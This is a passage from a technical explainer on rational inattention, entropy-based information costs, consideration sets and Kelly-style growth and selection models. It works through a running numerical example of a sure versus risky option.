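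Suppose the person must take the risky option whatever they learn. Good news raises the expected payoff and bad news lowers it, but honest beliefs average back to the prior, so the average expected payoff stays at 0.9. The deduction for acquiring information therefore only reduces the total. If each nat deducts 1, for example, learning the state exactly deducts 0.611 and leaves 0.289. The best policy is to learn nothing, which makes the option worth 0.9, between the cautious value of 0.336 and the wishful value of 1.906.

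The wishful thinker gets more than 0.9 because they can adopt the good belief every time by accepting a penalty, whereas someone who learns honestly must get bad news as often as the prior implies. Honest information has value only when there is another action to switch to. If the sure option is also available, a person who could learn the state without a penalty would take the risk only in the good state and get 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for the best choice without information.

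## What does an inattentive person's choice reveal about the state?

Rational inattention is a model of someone who decides what to find out before acting, when learning takes effort. Christopher Sims introduced it in macroeconomics in 1998. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* works out what the model implies for choices among separate options, such as the sure option and the risky one.

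The person starts with the prior and picks a source of signals about the state. The source can be as precise as they like, and its precision can differ across states. They see a signal, update by Bayes' rule, and take the action with the highest expected payoff. The penalty for using the source is λ times the mutual information between signal and state, which is the average fall in entropy from the prior to the updated belief. Matějka and McKay motivate this measure with someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers their payoff by the same amount, because mutual information tracks the average number of questions they need.

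A good source never sends two different signals that lead to the same action. The person would be paying to tell them apart and then ignoring the difference. Each action therefore goes with a single signal and a single belief, and the probabilities P(a|ω) of taking action a in state ω describe the whole plan. The person chooses them to maximise

Σ p(ω) P(a|ω) u(a, ω) − λ Σ p(ω) P(a|ω) log( P(a|ω) / P(a) ), summed over actions and states,

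where P(a) = Σ p(ω) P(a|ω) is the overall probability of the action.

### Solving for the choice probabilities

The second sum is the average, over states, of the KL divergence of the choice probabilities in that state from the overall ones. This resembles the deliberation penalty in the opening section, except that the base distribution is now the person's own average behaviour. For any other base q,

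Σ p(ω) KL(P(·|ω), q) = mutual information + KL(P, q),

so the average divergence is smallest when q equals P. We can therefore let the person choose the base as well, and they will choose their own average.

Once the base is fixed, each state poses the opening section's problem separately, and the solution is exponential tilting:

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp(u(a, ω)/λ) / D(ω), where D(ω) = Σ P(b) exp(u(b, ω)/λ), summed over actions b.

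The value achieved in state ω is λ log D(ω). What remains is to choose the overall probabilities to maximise the average of these values,

Σ p(ω) λ log Σ P(a) exp(u(a, ω)/λ).

Matějka and McKay derive the same rule with Lagrange multipliers. It has the form of a softmax rule with a base, but the base, P(a), is part of the solution and depends on the prior, the payoffs and λ.

In the running example, the reduced problem has one unknown, the overall probability r of taking the risk. With λ = 1, the person maximises

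0.3 log(2.718 + 17.367r) + 0.7 log(2.718 − 1.718r).

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = 0.365. The sums D are 9.058 in the good state and 2.091 in the bad one, so the person takes the risk with probability 0.809 in the good state and 0.175 in the bad. Their average payoff is 1.363, and subtracting the information cost of 0.186 leaves 1.177. Always playing safe would give 1, and learning the state exactly would give 0.989 after the information cost.

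The table shows how behaviour changes with the information cost.

| λ | Takes the risk in the good state | Takes the risk in the bad state | Takes the risk overall | Belief in the good state when taking the risk | Belief in the good state when playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.064 | 0.334 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.809 | 0.175 | 0.365 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
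| 2 | 0.599 | 0.250 | 0.355 | 0.506 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.310 | 0.198 | 0.232 | 0.402 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.300 |

As information becomes harder to acquire, the overall frequency of risk-taking rises and then falls, so by itself it is a poor guide to how well informed the person is. The difference in that frequency between the two states is a better guide because it shrinks steadily.

### The revealed posterior

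Now take the position of an observer who knows the prior and the choice probabilities but sees only which action the person takes. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief after seeing action a is p(ω)P(a|ω)/P(a). Substituting the solution cancels P(a) and gives

revealed posterior = p(ω) exp(u(a, ω)/λ) / D(ω).

If β = 1/λ, the tilted belief from the previous section has the same numerator as the revealed posterior. The tilted belief divides it by a constant for each action that makes the probabilities sum to 1, while the revealed posterior divides it by D(ω), which varies with the state but not with the action. Dividing by D(ω) lowers the weight of states in which the person does well anyway. In the example, it cuts the odds on the good state by a factor of 9.058/2.091 = 4.33.

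| | After the risky option | After the sure option | Average over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted belief in the good state | 0.896 | 0.300 | 0.724 |
| Revealed posterior for the good state | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.300 |

The two formulas differ most clearly for the sure option. Tilting leaves the probability of the good state at 0.3, but someone who plays safe has usually received bad news first, so an observer who knows this lowers it to 0.090. Tilting 0.090 instead of 0.3 by the risky option's payoffs gives 0.665, which is the observer's belief after seeing the risky option chosen.

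The revealed posteriors sum to 1 over states only because P(a) is optimal. With r = 0.5, the formula for the risky option gives probabilities of 0.528 and 0.377, which sum to 0.905. A sum below 1 means the person takes the risk too often.

An inattentive person holds a single belief whenever they take a given action, so the revealed posterior is also what they believed when they acted. This does not hold for the wishful thinker, who takes the risk equally often in both states. An observer who records the state in which each choice was made can therefore tell the two people apart.

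### Finding the base by iteration

With many options and states, no general formula gives P(a). *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) points to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from information theory. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (Hihn, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) gives the two equations it alternates between. The algorithm starts with any overall probabilities that are all positive, tilts them in each state to get P(a|ω), averages the results over states to get new overall probabilities, and repeats.

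Starting from r = 0.5, tilting gives 0.881 in the good state and 0.269 in the bad. The average is 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.269, or 0.4525. The next three rounds give 0.421, 0.401 and 0.388, and the tenth gives 0.3665. Each round closes a little over a third of the remaining gap to 0.365.

Neither step can lower the objective, because tilting gives the optimal choice probabilities for a given base, and averaging gives the optimal base for given choice probabilities. However, an option that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so a poorly chosen starting point can exclude a good option.

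The iteration can also be read as habit formation, in which a person tilts away from habit in each situation and their habits drift towards what they usually do. Hihn and colleagues build a similar system, in which a Metropolis-type sampler makes each decision and a neural network learns from the decisions to propose better starting points for later ones.

### What stays fixed when payoffs and priors change

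The revealed posteriors for two actions share the divisor D(ω), which cancels when we take their ratio. For any two actions that the person sometimes takes,

log( posterior of ω after a / posterior of ω after b ) = ( u(a, ω) − u(b, ω) ) / λ.

Caplin and Dean (2013) call this the invariant likelihood ratio in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*. In the good state, the risky option pays 2 more than the sure one, and the log ratio is log(0.665/0.090) = 2. In the bad state, the risky option pays 1 less, and the log ratio is log(0.335/0.910) = −1.

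The equation lets an observer who knows the payoffs calculate λ from how often a person chooses each action in one decision problem, and then predict their choices in others, including how mistakes respond to incentives. Suppose that two states are equally likely, each of two actions is right in one of them, and a mistake lowers the payoff by c. The person is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c/λ)). If they are right 73 per cent of the time, the observer can infer that λ equals c, and predict that they will be right 88 per cent of the time when c doubles. The model has no other parameter that could be adjusted if this prediction is wrong.

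Suppose the prior probability of the good state rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The revealed posteriors for the good state stay the same, at 0.665 when the person takes the risk and 0.090 when they don't. The person just takes the risk more often, with probability 0.539 instead of 0.365, so that the two posteriors, weighted by how often the person makes each choice, average to the new prior of 0.4. The wishful thinker's tilted belief, by contrast, rises from 0.896 to 0.931.

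Caplin and Dean call this property locally invariant posteriors and explain it with a graph. Each action has a curve showing its expected payoff plus λ times the entropy of the belief, with the belief on the horizontal axis. If a plan splits the prior into two beliefs, a straight line connects the corresponding points on the curves. The plan's value is the height of that line at the prior, minus a constant. The best line lies on or above both curves and touches them at 0.090 and 0.665. Moving the prior between these points changes where the height is measured, but not where the line touches the curves.

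The person learns nothing if the prior is below 0.090, where they always play safe, or above 0.665, where they always take the risk. Between those values, an observer who sees the person take the risk should put the probability of the good state at 0.665, whether the prior was 0.2 or 0.6. When the risky choice is buying a product, the observer can therefore infer the average quality of products on the market only from how often people buy, because the belief behind each purchase is the same.

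### Options that nobody considers

The softmax rule gives every option some probability, but an inattentive person can ignore some options completely. The penalty depends on how far the person's choice probabilities in each state depart from their average across states. If the person drops an option in every state, its average probability also falls to zero, so that option adds nothing to the penalty.

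Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that the model implies consideration sets, a term from marketing for the few options that a buyer takes seriously. The condition for leaving out option a is

Σ p(ω) exp(u(a, ω)/λ) / D(ω) ≤ 1,

and the sum equals 1 for every option that the person uses. Matějka and McKay's choice formula alone is not enough to find the set. Always taking the sure option satisfies it, as does always taking the risky one, since an option with probability zero puts no demands on the formula. The inequality rules out these false solutions.

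With λ = 1, the person in the running example ignores a third option worth x in the good state and y in the bad state if

0.0331 exp(x) + 0.3348 exp(y) ≤ 1.

An option worth 2 in the good state and 0.5 in the bad gives 0.797, which is below the threshold of 1, so the person ignores it, even though it pays 0.95 on average and the risky option pays only 0.9. An option worth 0 in the good state and 1.1 in the bad gives 1.039. It has the lowest average payoff of the four, 0.77, but the person will sometimes take it because it is slightly better than the sure option when the news is bad. An option's average payoff therefore doesn't determine whether the person considers it. Caplin and colleagues write that, in general, analysts can identify the set of options a person considers only "holistically".

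The problem is much simpler when exactly one of several goods is of high quality, worth 1, and the others are worth 0. Dean shows that the person then considers a good if its prior probability of being the high-quality one exceeds a cutoff, which equals the total prior of the K goods they consider divided by K + exp(1/λ) − 1. For four goods with priors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and λ = 1, the cutoff is 0.215, so the person considers only the first two and chooses them with overall probabilities 0.770 and 0.230. If the third good is the best, they never find out. At λ = 0.5 they would also consider the third good, and at λ = 0.3 they would consider all four.

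The person's choice has a 58 per cent chance of being right, whichever of the two goods they choose. They need stronger evidence to choose the second good, which makes up for its lower prior.

The edge of the consideration set is also where the revealed posterior and the tilted belief meet. Suppose the person always plays safe and wonders whether to take the risk on rare occasions. If c is the payoff of the sure option, the condition for starting to do so is

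λ log Σ p(ω) exp(u(risky, ω)/λ) > c.

The left-hand side is the wishful thinker's value for the risky option when β = 1/λ. Both people therefore start taking the risk when λ falls below about 9.8, and at that point both assign probability 0.368 to the good state. An honest learner who acts very rarely can act only on unusually good news, and the slightly bad news they get the rest of the time barely changes their belief. As λ falls further, the learner takes the risk more often and can't be as selective, so the two people's beliefs start to differ.

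Caplin and Dean prove that an inattentive person never needs more actions than there are states. With only two states, an optimal shopper offered a hundred products could limit their choices to two.

### When plain logit returns

If the options look alike before the person learns anything, the overall probabilities of choosing each one are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary softmax rule with β = 1/λ. Matějka and McKay require only that the prior stay the same however one permutes the options' payoffs, and that the payoffs differ with positive probability. If one of two identical-looking boxes contains 3 and the other 0, a person with λ = 1 opens the box containing 3 with probability 0.953.

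This derivation explains the randomness differently from Yellott's. The person's tastes are fixed, without Gumbel noise, and they make errors because they chose not to learn more about the state. But the derivation assumes a particular cost of information, just as Yellott's assumes a particular noise distribution.

Plain logit fails here because the sure and risky options do not look alike in advance. It would give log-odds for the risky option of 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad. The actual log-odds are 1.446 and −1.554, both lower by 0.554. This shift is log(0.365/0.635), which reflects how often the person takes the risk overall and would change if the prior did. An analyst would mistake it for a constant distaste for risk.

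A version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) still holds within a single decision problem. The odds between two actions in a given state depend only on their overall probabilities and their own payoffs in that state. If two states differ only in a third action's payoff, the odds between the original two actions are the same in both states. Changing the menu or the prior changes the overall probabilities, which may change the odds.

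This answers Debreu's objection for people who know what they are choosing from. Suppose someone offers a second ticket for the same gamble as the risky option. The person maximises an expression that depends only on the total probability of the two tickets, so they still take the gamble 36.5 per cent of the time, divided between the tickets in any way. Under the softmax of expected utility with a uniform base, the second ticket would raise the total from 47.5 to 64.4 per cent.

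Matějka and McKay extend the argument to options that are similar but not identical. In their example, a train is worth 0.5 for certain, and each of two buses is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The table gives the solution for λ = 0.4.

| Correlation between the buses | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 (any split is optimal) |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.425 |
| Below about −0.31 | 0 | 0.500 |

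As the correlation between the two buses' speeds falls, at least one bus is more likely to be fast, and the person concentrates on finding out which. At a correlation of −0.31, both buses are slow 17 per cent of the time, which makes the train the best option, but checking for that case is not worth the effort.

The repair depends on knowing in advance which options are similar. If a newcomer cannot tell buses from trains, all three vehicles seem alike to them, so the model reduces to plain logit and Debreu's objection applies again. In nested logit, the modeller has to know which options belong together, whereas here the decision maker has to know this and the modeller has to know what the decision maker knows.

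### How a new option can help an old one

If choices come from random utilities, adding an option can't make any existing option more likely to be chosen. Economists call this rule regularity, and an inattentive person can violate it. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example that also applies to the sure and risky options.

Let λ = 1 again, but let the prior probability of the good state be 0.05. This is below 0.090, so the person always takes the sure option. Now add a third option that pays 3 in the bad state and −3 in the good one. It is attractive because the bad state is likely, but the possible loss makes it worth checking the state first. Sometimes the person learns that the state is probably good, and then the risky option is best. The person no longer takes the sure option, and the probability of choosing the risky option rises from 0 to 0.050 overall and from 0 to 0.955 in the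 good state.

No random utility model can reproduce the choices from both menus. *Attentional Complements* concludes more generally that limited attention can make goods look like complements in the data even when they are substitutes in people's preferences. An economist who ignores attention might infer that the third option makes the risky one more enjoyable, when it only gives the person a reason to gather information.

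The model does rule out another kind of perverse behaviour. If an option becomes better in some states and worse in none, the person never takes it less often. This can fail when someone else chooses the signals. Matějka and McKay's counterexample has two equally likely states. The first action pays −2 in one state and 4 in the other, while the second pays 0 and −2. The signal reports the second action's payoff with a little noise, which reveals the state, so the person takes the second action half the time. If the second action improves to pay 0 in both states, the signal no longer reveals anything about the state. The person then always takes the first action, because its average payoff is 1 and the second's is 0. Someone who could choose what to learn would look at the first action's payoff instead.

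### Is entropy the right price?

All these results use mutual information to measure what a person learns. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, study a wider family of measures. Let T be a strictly convex function of beliefs, and let the cost of a plan be the average of T over the beliefs the plan leads to, minus T at the prior. They call such costs uniformly posterior-separable. If T can also change with the prior, the cost is only posterior-separable. Setting T to −λ times entropy gives λ times mutual information.

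The picture with the two curves works for any such T, so locally invariant posteriors and the limit on the number of actions hold throughout the uniform family, but the exponential formula does not. Suppose T is the sum of the squared probabilities, which corresponds to the Tsallis entropy with k = 2. In the running example, the revealed posteriors are then 0.707 after the risky option and exactly 0 after the sure one. The person always takes the risk in the good state and takes it 17.8 per cent of the time in the bad state. Under the entropy cost, a person with a positive λ never becomes certain, because the marginal cost rises without limit as the posterior approaches 0 or 1. The choice between these functions resembles the choice between softmax and sparsemax.

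Within the uniform family, only the entropy cost has a property that Caplin and colleagues call invariance under compression. Suppose the bad state comes in two varieties, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and each option pays the same in both. Under the entropy cost, the person behaves the same way in both varieties as they did before the split, because only payoffs and their probabilities matter. In the published version of the paper, Caplin, Dean and their co-authors show that only the entropy cost is consistent with both this property and locally invariant posteriors.

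The property is hard to believe as a description of perception because it implies that all states are equally easy to tell apart. If a bet depends on whether a screen shows more red dots than blue, the person should be as accurate with 51 red dots out of 100 as with 90. Laboratory subjects depart from the entropy model in this respect and in how they respond to incentives. Caplin and colleagues describe the model as an ideal form of limited attention, which is a reasonable way to use it. It shows what someone would do if facts were worth learning only for their effect on payoffs and were all equally hard to learn.

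Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *The Cost of Information*, start instead from the idea that two independent tests should cost twice as much as one. A cost proportional to mutual information violates this. Take two equally likely states and a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The first test provides 0.193 nats and a second adds only 0.126, so the second costs a third less. The cost also depends on what the person already believes, unlike a laboratory's price for a blood test. If one state has a prior of 0.01, the same test provides 0.008 nats and costs about 4 per cent as much as it did with equally likely states.

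Their alternative cost is a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the signal distributions in each pair of states. Each pair has its own coefficient, which can be higher for states that are hard to tell apart. Doubling the number of tests doubles the cost, and certainty has infinite cost. If the coefficients do not depend on the prior, the revealed posteriors change with the prior, so the cost is posterior-separable but not uniformly posterior-separable.

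Which cost is appropriate depends on where the information comes from. The constant price per test suits someone who pays for experiments. Mutual information fits better when evidence is freely available but people can absorb only so much of it, as Sims supposed. Dean notes that the uniform family of costs captures many forms of sequential learning, in which a person learns in small steps and can stop as soon as they know enough. This is a reason to use the uniform family, but not to prefer the exponential within it.

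*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) replaces entropy with a class of generalised entropies and shows that every additive random utility model, including nested logit and the model with normal noise, then has a rational inattention model with the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. A good fit to nested logit is therefore not evidence that people have noisy tastes rather than limited attention. Dean notes that this kind of equivalence holds only within a single choice problem. When the menu or the prior changes, the overall probabilities adjust in one model but not in the other, so the models make different predictions.

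### Learning what the options are

So far we have assumed that the person knows each option's payoff in each state and is unsure only about the state. Someone choosing health insurance may also be unsure what the plans cover. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) argues that the standard cost cannot distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

Engh's example has two unlabelled contracts, one with high coverage and one with low, and a consumer whose health risk is equally likely to be high or low. The consumer wants the contract that matches their risk. An adviser who says "take the first one" reveals neither what the contract covers nor how healthy the consumer is, but the advice carries log 2 nats about the two facts together. It would still carry log 2 nats if the consumer already knew their own risk, so the standard cost is the same in both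 cases.

To separate the two, Engh introduces an ambient distribution φ, which describes how often the person would come across each kind of option without trying. The cost has one part for filtering the options and another for matching them to the state:

λ [ η KL(P, φ) + mutual information ], with η between 0 and 1.

The choice rule becomes

P(a|ω) proportional to φ(a)^η P(a)^(1−η) exp(u(a, ω)/λ).

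At η = 0 this is Matějka and McKay's rule, and at η = 1 it is the rule that tilts from a fixed base. In the running example, with λ = 1 and equal exposure to both options, the person takes the risk 36.5 per cent of the time at η = 0, 42.9 per cent at η = 0.5 and 45.2 per cent at η = 1.

When η is positive, the person chooses every option some of the time, so none drops out of the consideration set. With a prior of 0.05 and η = 0.5, the person takes the risk 17.7 per cent of the time, whereas Matějka and McKay's person never does. Even an option that is worse than another by 1 in every state gets chosen. If these are the only two options and the person encounters them equally often, they end up with the worse one 11.9 per cent of the time. Engh stresses that they do not choose it knowingly. They choose a label without being sure which option it stands for, and becoming certain would take too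 much attention.

This is a more believable account of bad insurance choices than one in which people never buy a dominated plan, but it requires measuring the distribution φ. In a single market, φ is easily confused with tastes, since both make some options more popular in every state. Engh proposes to separate them by observing what happens when a new product enters. Restricting η to at most 1 is also an assumption, because the idea of filtering and matching doesn't require filtering to be the easier of the two.

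In the model, a comparison website, or anyone else who controls what people see, can make them better off by showing an option more often if they choose it more than they encounter it, and less often in the opposite case. This saves them some filtering. At η = 1, the adjustment is the Blahut–Arimoto iteration. Exposure to the risky option would fall from 50 per cent to 45.2, then to 42.1, and eventually to 36.5, while the value of the choice would rise from 1.164 to 1.177. The calculation uses one prior and one set of payoffs for all users. If tastes differ, moving exposure towards the average user's choices can hide options that suit a minority.

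## Can growth and selection produce the same pattern without deliberation?

In the models so far, the KL term represents something the decision maker gives up, such as effort, attention or an accurate view of the odds. Steiner and colleagues show that the same term appears in a growing population where nobody gives up anything. Each agent starts with one unit of wealth. In every period, they take an action, a state occurs, and their wealth is multiplied by exp(payoff). In the running example, the sure option multiplies wealth by 2.718, while the risky one multiplies it by 20.09 in the good state and by 1 in the bad. The model also describes reproduction, with exp(payoff) as the expected number of surviving offspring.

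An observer then picks a random dollar from the population's total wealth and asks what its owner did and which states they encountered. Agents whose choices turned out well own more dollars, so this sample over-represents them.

### When each agent has separate luck

Suppose first that every agent draws their own state in each period. In a very large population, almost exactly 30 per cent of the risk-takers meet the good state every time. If everyone takes the risk, total wealth grows by a factor of 0.3 × 20.09 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.726 per period. If everyone takes action a for T periods, total wealth is

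( Σ p(ω) exp(u(a, ω)) )^T,

so its growth rate is log Σ p(ω) exp(u(a, ω)). This is 1.906 for the risky option and 1 for the sure one. A mixture of the two would only average the factors 6.726 and 2.718, so growth is fastest when everyone takes the risk.

An average unit of wealth grows to 6.726 units, of which 6.026 belong to agents who met the good state. The owner of a random dollar therefore met the good state with probability 0.896, which is the wishful thinker's tilted belief. The same probability applies to every earlier period, because each dollar can be traced back to the one it grew from. A statistician who interviewed the owners of random dollars would conclude that the good state occurs 89.6 per cent of the time. Steiner and colleagues point out that the pessimistic tilt used in models of caution corrects this bias. Tilting 0.896 by the risky option's payoffs with β = −1 returns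 it to 0.3.

A typical risk-taker meets the good state 30 per cent of the time, so their wealth grows at a rate of 0.9, compared with 1 for the sure option. After 100 periods, only about 22 per cent of risk-takers are richer than they would have been if they had always chosen the sure option.

### Why a few lucky agents own almost everything

Large deviations theory, which studies the probabilities of very unusual averages, explains how total wealth can grow so much faster than typical wealth. We can sort the risk-takers by x, the fraction of the T periods in which they experienced the good state.

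1. There are roughly exp(T × H(x)) sequences of states with this fraction, where H(x) is the entropy of a distribution with probabilities x and 1 − x.
2. Each such sequence has probability exp(T × (x log 0.3 + (1 − x) log 0.7)). Multiplying by the number of sequences shows that the group makes up about exp(−T × KL(x, 0.3)) of the population, where KL(x, 0.3) compares a frequency of x with one of 0.3.
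3. Each member has wealth exp(3xT), so the group as a whole has about exp(T × (3x − KL(x, 0.3))).
4. As T increases, the group with the largest exponent outgrows all the others combined, and its growth rate becomes that of the whole population.

| Fraction of good states, x | Growth of each member's wealth | Rate at which the group shrinks | Growth of the group's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
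| 0.600 | 1.800 | 0.192 | 1.608 |
| 0.896 | 2.688 | 0.782 | 1.906 |
| 1.000 | 3.000 | 1.204 | 1.796 |

Finding the largest exponent is the same problem the wishful thinker solves, except that the rarity of good luck replaces the penalty for self-deception. Almost all the wealth ends up with agents who met the good state about 89.6 per cent of the time, and their share of the population shrinks at a rate of 0.782, or by about 54 per cent per period. After ten periods, agents who have met the good state at least eight times are 0.16 per cent of the population and already own 92 per cent of the wealth.

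*Mutation, selection, and ancestry in branching models* applies the same argument to organisms that mutate as they reproduce, rather than to wealth, and calls it a "largest exponent wins" principle. Yamauchi, Nozoe and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits*, use real family trees of bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. One can sample a line of descent by starting with an ancestor and following a random daughter at each division, or by picking a living cell and tracing its ancestors.

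Suppose a cell divides and only one daughter divides again, leaving three cells. Sampling forwards means starting from the first cell and picking a daughter at random at each division, which leads to the undivided daughter half the time. Sampling backwards means picking one of the three final cells at random and tracing its ancestry, so the undivided daughter is picked only a third of the time. In general, sampling backwards tilts the forward probability of each lineage by exp(D log 2), where D is the number of divisions in that lineage. This requires no assumption about how cells grow. Yamauchi and colleagues measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the forward and backward distributions.

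### When everyone faces the same state

Now suppose that all agents meet the same state in each period, as farmers in one valley have the same weather. If everyone takes the risk, the growth rate is 3 in good periods and 0 in bad ones. About 30 per cent of periods are good, so the long-run rate is 0.9. Playing safe gives 1, but a mixture does better than either. If a share α(a) of the population's wealth goes into action a in every period, the long-run growth rate is

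Σ p(ω) log Σ α(a) exp(u(a, ω)).

The inner sum adds up wealth across agents who meet the same state, and the outer sum averages growth over periods. With separate luck, agents meet different states at the same time and their wealth adds up, so the average over states is inside the logarithm.

The inattentive person with λ = 1 maximised the same expression, so the best share to put at risk is again 0.365, and the growth rate is 1.177.

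John Kelly studied this problem in 1956 for an investor who divides their wealth among several assets and restores the same proportions every period. *Growth and Likelihood* (Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) adapts a textbook proof that, with probability 1, no strategy has a higher long-run growth rate than the best such mixture, even if it responds to past states. Under this mixture, the risky asset makes up 80.9 per cent of wealth after a good period and 17.5 per cent after a bad one. Weighted by the probability of each kind of period, these shares average 36.5 per cent, which is the original share, so restoring the original proportions moves no wealth between the assets on average.

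The same condition determines whether Kelly's portfolio excludes an asset and whether an inattentive person's consideration set excludes an option. Samuelson and Steiner (2025) write in *Growth and Redistribution* that this coincidence prompted their interest in growth. In an example from *Growth and Likelihood*, a planner divides an economy's wealth among five people every period. One of them always earns a gross return of 1.2 but receives no wealth. Three others would go bankrupt on their own but receive wealth because each does well in a different state. The economy grows at a rate of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the best of the five alone.

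Biologists call such a mixture bet-hedging. *Playing it safe* (2023) describes bacteria that switch at random between a type that grows but dies if it meets an antibiotic and a resistant type that survives but does not grow. According to the paper, the proportion of each type should match the probability of the environment that suits it. This is exact only if each type leaves no living cells in the other's environment. Suppose instead that the resistant cells survive in both environments without growing, and that the others multiply by g when there is no antibiotic, which has probability p. The best share of growing cells is then p − (1 − p)/(g − 1), or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.5 and g = 2, all the cells should be resistant.

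### Owners who look informed

In the hedging population, each agent takes the risk with probability 0.365, independently of everyone else and without knowing the state. But the owner of a randomly chosen dollar took the risk with probability 0.809 if the period was good and 0.175 if it was bad. These probabilities equal the inattentive person's choice probabilities. A researcher who sampled by wealth might conclude that the owners had weighed the value of information against its cost, although no agent had learned anything about the state.

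The large-deviations argument applies here too, but now all agents have the same history of states, and an agent's luck is how well its actions happen to match those states. By chance, some agents took the risk more often in good periods than in bad ones. A stronger match makes an agent richer but is rarer, and the group that dominates has the best balance between the two. Its members' wealth grows at a rate of 1.363 while their share of the population shrinks at a rate of 0.186, so the group's total wealth grows at 1.177. The rate at which its share shrinks equals the inattentive person's information cost.

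Genuine information would make the whole population grow faster. Suppose that before each period, a public forecast puts the probability of the good state at 0.5 a third of the time and at 0.2 otherwise. The mutual information between forecast and state is 0.046 nats, and growth rises by the same amount, to 1.224. Agents take more risk after the better forecast and less after the worse one, but overall they still take risks 36.5 per cent of the time. Steiner and colleagues prove that this holds for any payoffs, provided that no forecast takes beliefs outside the range of the revealed posteriors, here 0.090 to 0.665.

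Within the same range, a mistaken prior lowers growth by the KL divergence of the true prior from the mistaken one. A population that hedges as if the good state had probability 0.5 grows at 1.095, which is 0.082 less than one that uses the true prior.

### Planning for very unlikely futures

Kelly's investor plans for the typical future, in which the good state occurs 30 per cent of the time. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that most people who maximise expected utility should not do this, because rare futures can matter more. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, work out which futures matter for an investor who commits to a plan for a long time. The investor's utility from final wealth w is w^(1−η)/(1 − η), where a higher η means more aversion to risk. If shocks are independent over time, a plan with log return r(ω) in state ω is as good as a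 sure growth rate of

(1/(1 − η)) log Σ p(ω) exp((1 − η) r(ω)).

This is the log-sum-exp value with β = 1 − η. As before, one frequency of good states comes to dominate the calculation, and the investor chooses the Kelly portfolio for that frequency. Logarithmic utility is the limit as η approaches 1, where the dominant frequency is the typical one. The table applies this to the running example.

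| Risk aversion η | Frequency of good states the investor plans for | Share of wealth at risk | Growth in a typical future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.300 | 0.365 | 1.177 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 1.127 |

In a large population where each agent's luck is independent, some agents meet the good state 89.6 per cent of the time. A single investor who plans for that frequency almost certainly won't meet it over a long period, and will very probably end up with less than if they had played safe. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over such long periods.

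They also find that these investors would not give up any fixed fraction of their growth rate, however small, for a perfect forecast of how often each state will occur. One frequency dominates their expected utility and they already plan for it, so the forecast helps too little to affect the long-run rate. Public forecasts are still valuable in the hedging population because they give information about each period separately.

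The result changes for an investor who hopes for great wealth and fears ruin. In the paper's example, a stock returns 1.10 with probability 0.95 and 0.20 otherwise, while cash always returns 0.97. An investor with utility w − 1/w is almost indifferent to risk when rich, but puts only about 87 per cent of their wealth in the stock because they fear ruin. An analyst would typically see only histories in which the investor became rich, and would find this caution puzzling because the preference that explains it concerns futures that almost never occur.

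### Where the equivalence stops

The growth model fixes β. If payoffs are logarithms of growth factors, β equals the length of a period, which the example set to 1. Suppose periods are a tenth as long, each with a tenth of the payoff and a fresh draw of the state. Then β is 0.1 and λ is 10. With these values, both the wishful thinker and the inattentive person always play safe. So do both growing populations, because luck averages out too quickly to matter. Steiner and colleagues note that standard models in finance take a different limit, in which returns over a fixed length of time remain uncertain however short the periods become.

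The assumption of a vast population also matters. With a million agents whose luck is independent, the group that should dominate is expected to have fewer than one member after about 18 periods. If nobody shares wealth, total growth eventually falls towards the typical rate of 0.9. Reproduction avoids this problem while the population keeps growing, because each descendant gets a new draw of luck.

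Hedging may also benefit the population but leave its typical member worse off. An agent who takes the risk 36.5 per cent of the time and keeps whatever they earn has a typical growth rate of 0.964, less than the 1 they would get by playing safe. Selection can favour a genotype that produces this mixture, and a planner can redistribute wealth to support it, but self-interested agents who want steady growth would not adopt it.

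The derivations also assume that states are independent over time. The match between actions and states then appears only after the payoffs arrive, and it does not help predict the next period's state. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) model persistent environments in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*. The better-suited type multiplies while conditions last, so the population's make-up carries information about the current environment, which is likely to continue. Steiner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a dynamic version of rational inattention describes the best hedge in such cases. Eden and colleagues show that persistence also makes unusual frequencies more likely than the KL formula implies.

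To find out whether people paid attention, a researcher has to record everyone's action before the payoffs arrive and count each person equally, regardless of wealth. The uninformed population takes the risk equally often in both states, whereas inattentive learners take it far more often in the good one. The two populations look the same if the records include only survivors or people sampled in proportion to their wealth.

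## How does the rule extend to decisions made in sequence?

In a sequential problem, today's action affects which options a person has tomorrow. The person's current situation, called the decision state, determines the available actions. Each action brings a payoff now and leads, possibly at random, to another decision state. To apply the tilting rule, we need a utility for each action that includes its future consequences.

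Suppose the decision maker in the running example can take the sure option today, worth 1, or wait. If they wait, they learn tomorrow whether the state is good and then choose between the sure option and the risky one. Let β be 1 and the base uniform on both days. We can work backwards from tomorrow:

- If the state is good, the options are worth 3 and 1, and the choice is worth log(½ × 20.09 + ½ × 2.72) = 2.434.
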